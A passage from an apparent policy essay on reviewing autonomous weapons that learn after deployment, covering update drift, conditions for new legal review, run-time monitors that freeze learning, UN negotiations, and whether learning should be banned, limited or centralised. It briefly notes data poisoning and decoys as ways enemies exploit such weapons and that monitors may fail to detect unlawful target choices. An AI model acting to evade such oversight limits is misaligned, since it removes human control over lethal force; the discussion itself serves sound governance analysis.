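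Small changes can also add up, even if none of them seems to need a review. Suppose each daily update changes how the software classifies a random 1% of vehicles, and no later update reverses an earlier one. After 30 days, the software would classify about 26% of vehicles differently from the version that the lawyers reviewed. It is therefore more sensible to compare each new version with the reviewed one than with the previous day's.

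A percentage alone is still a poor trigger, because a change affecting 1% of vehicles could include every ambulance. Lawyers would do better to identify the facts on which their conclusion depended and require a new review if any of them changed. For example, they might need to look again if:

- the weapon can now select a kind of target that the review did not cover;
- it mistakes protected people or objects for targets more often than the reviewers accepted;
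- it can now operate in surroundings that they had excluded;
- it no longer obeys a limit on which the approval depended.

Faster route planning would not normally meet any of these conditions, unless the new routes took an armed vehicle into an excluded area.

Reviewers could also examine the learning procedure in advance and approve a range of permitted changes. They would need evidence that every version within the range would be lawful to use, which is far more than they need for one fixed version. A run-time monitor could then freeze learning at the edge of the range until lawyers had reviewed the proposed change. This might work for a limit on area or time. A limit on the rate of mistaken identity would be much harder to monitor, because in combat people may never find out which targets were mistakes.

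### The UN negotiations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In its 2023 report, the expert group for these talks included measures such as limits on a weapon's types of target and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. A monitor can check most of these limits directly. As with any run-time monitor, designers would have to ensure that the learning procedure cannot change the limits.

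The group's 2025 draft for a possible agreement refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Learning can weaken that judgement and control even if a person can always switch the weapon off. An operator who trained on the March version may not be able to predict what the June version will do, and so may not know when to intervene. Under this wording, a state might need to retrain operators as well as retest the weapon after significant learned changes.

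Under its mandate, the group was to finish before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single country can block stronger wording. Its drafts indicate where governments might agree, but are not binding.

### The dispute over learning in the field

One option is to forbid learning after fielding for critical functions. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changes how it selects targets during use is an obvious candidate for such a ban. The best argument for a ban is that a commander who orders an attack must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do, and past tests cannot provide that knowledge if the weapon has since changed. In papers for the UN talks, China has also included learning in its description of unacceptable autonomous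 weapons. But the description appears to require several other features too, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so a ban drafted that way would not cover a learning weapon with an off switch.

The main reply, from the autonomy guidebook, is that a system that could have learned but does not may be exploitable. An enemy who finds a decoy that works on a frozen weapon can keep using it. This is a serious objection to freezing a weapon permanently, but a weaker one to banning only on-board learning, because engineers could still retrain the weapon elsewhere. The guidebook gives no measurements of how often enemies exploit fixed systems, and an enemy can also exploit a learning system by poisoning its data.

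A ban would need a definition of critical functions. A possible starting point is Directive 3000.09's list of functions related to engagement, which includes identifying, tracking and prioritising targets and timing the shot. Banning learning only in the components that perform these functions would leave a gap, because they depend on other components. If a camera's image-processing software kept learning, it could change which vehicles the frozen targeting software identified as tanks.

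**One option is to permit learning within verified limits.** The Political Declaration is compatible with this approach, and the Defense Department's guidebook includes methods for it. The strongest case for allowing it is damage during a mission. A controller that has to compensate for a jammed tail surface may have only seconds to adapt, too little time for a distant team to retrain it. If a proven monitor and backup keep the machine within safe physical limits, the controller can keep learning without invalidating the proof.

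One objection is that engineers can verify limits that guard against physical hazards such as collisions, but not limits that would keep the choice of target lawful. Individual limits may also miss harmful combinations, as they did in NASA's F-15. The case for relying on such limits is therefore much stronger for steering and flight control than for targeting.

In 2020, Porter and colleagues preferred systems that collect data in the field but learn centrally. The great advantage of this arrangement is that testers and lawyers examine a version that stays fixed until the next release. Directive 3000.09 also applies with little reinterpretation, because someone decides on each change and can arrange the tests and reviews that follow. Analysts can compare recordings from many vehicles before any recording affects the fleet.

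Here the objection about exploitation is that updates may arrive too slowly. If testing takes a day and is followed by ten days of legal review, an enemy's new decoy may work for at least eleven days, and longer against a vehicle with no radio link. Armed forces can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which routine updates need no new legal review. They can also give commanders a quick temporary remedy, such as forbidding the weapon to fire at the type of target the enemy is imitating. Because a bad update released centrally can reach every vehicle, it makes sense to install each update on a few vehicles first.

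Present evidence favors central learning for target selection. A frozen weapon poses a danger only until the next release, whereas nobody has shown how a monitor could reliably detect that a weapon has learned to choose unlawful targets. Learning within verified limits is easier to justify for controlling a damaged machine, where errors are measurable and delay can be fatal. One vehicle can use both policies if its designers keep the components separate. This is difficult when navigation and targeting share a camera network, because freezing the network for targeting also stops navigation from adapting. Designers could install two networks, but the vehicle would need more computing power.
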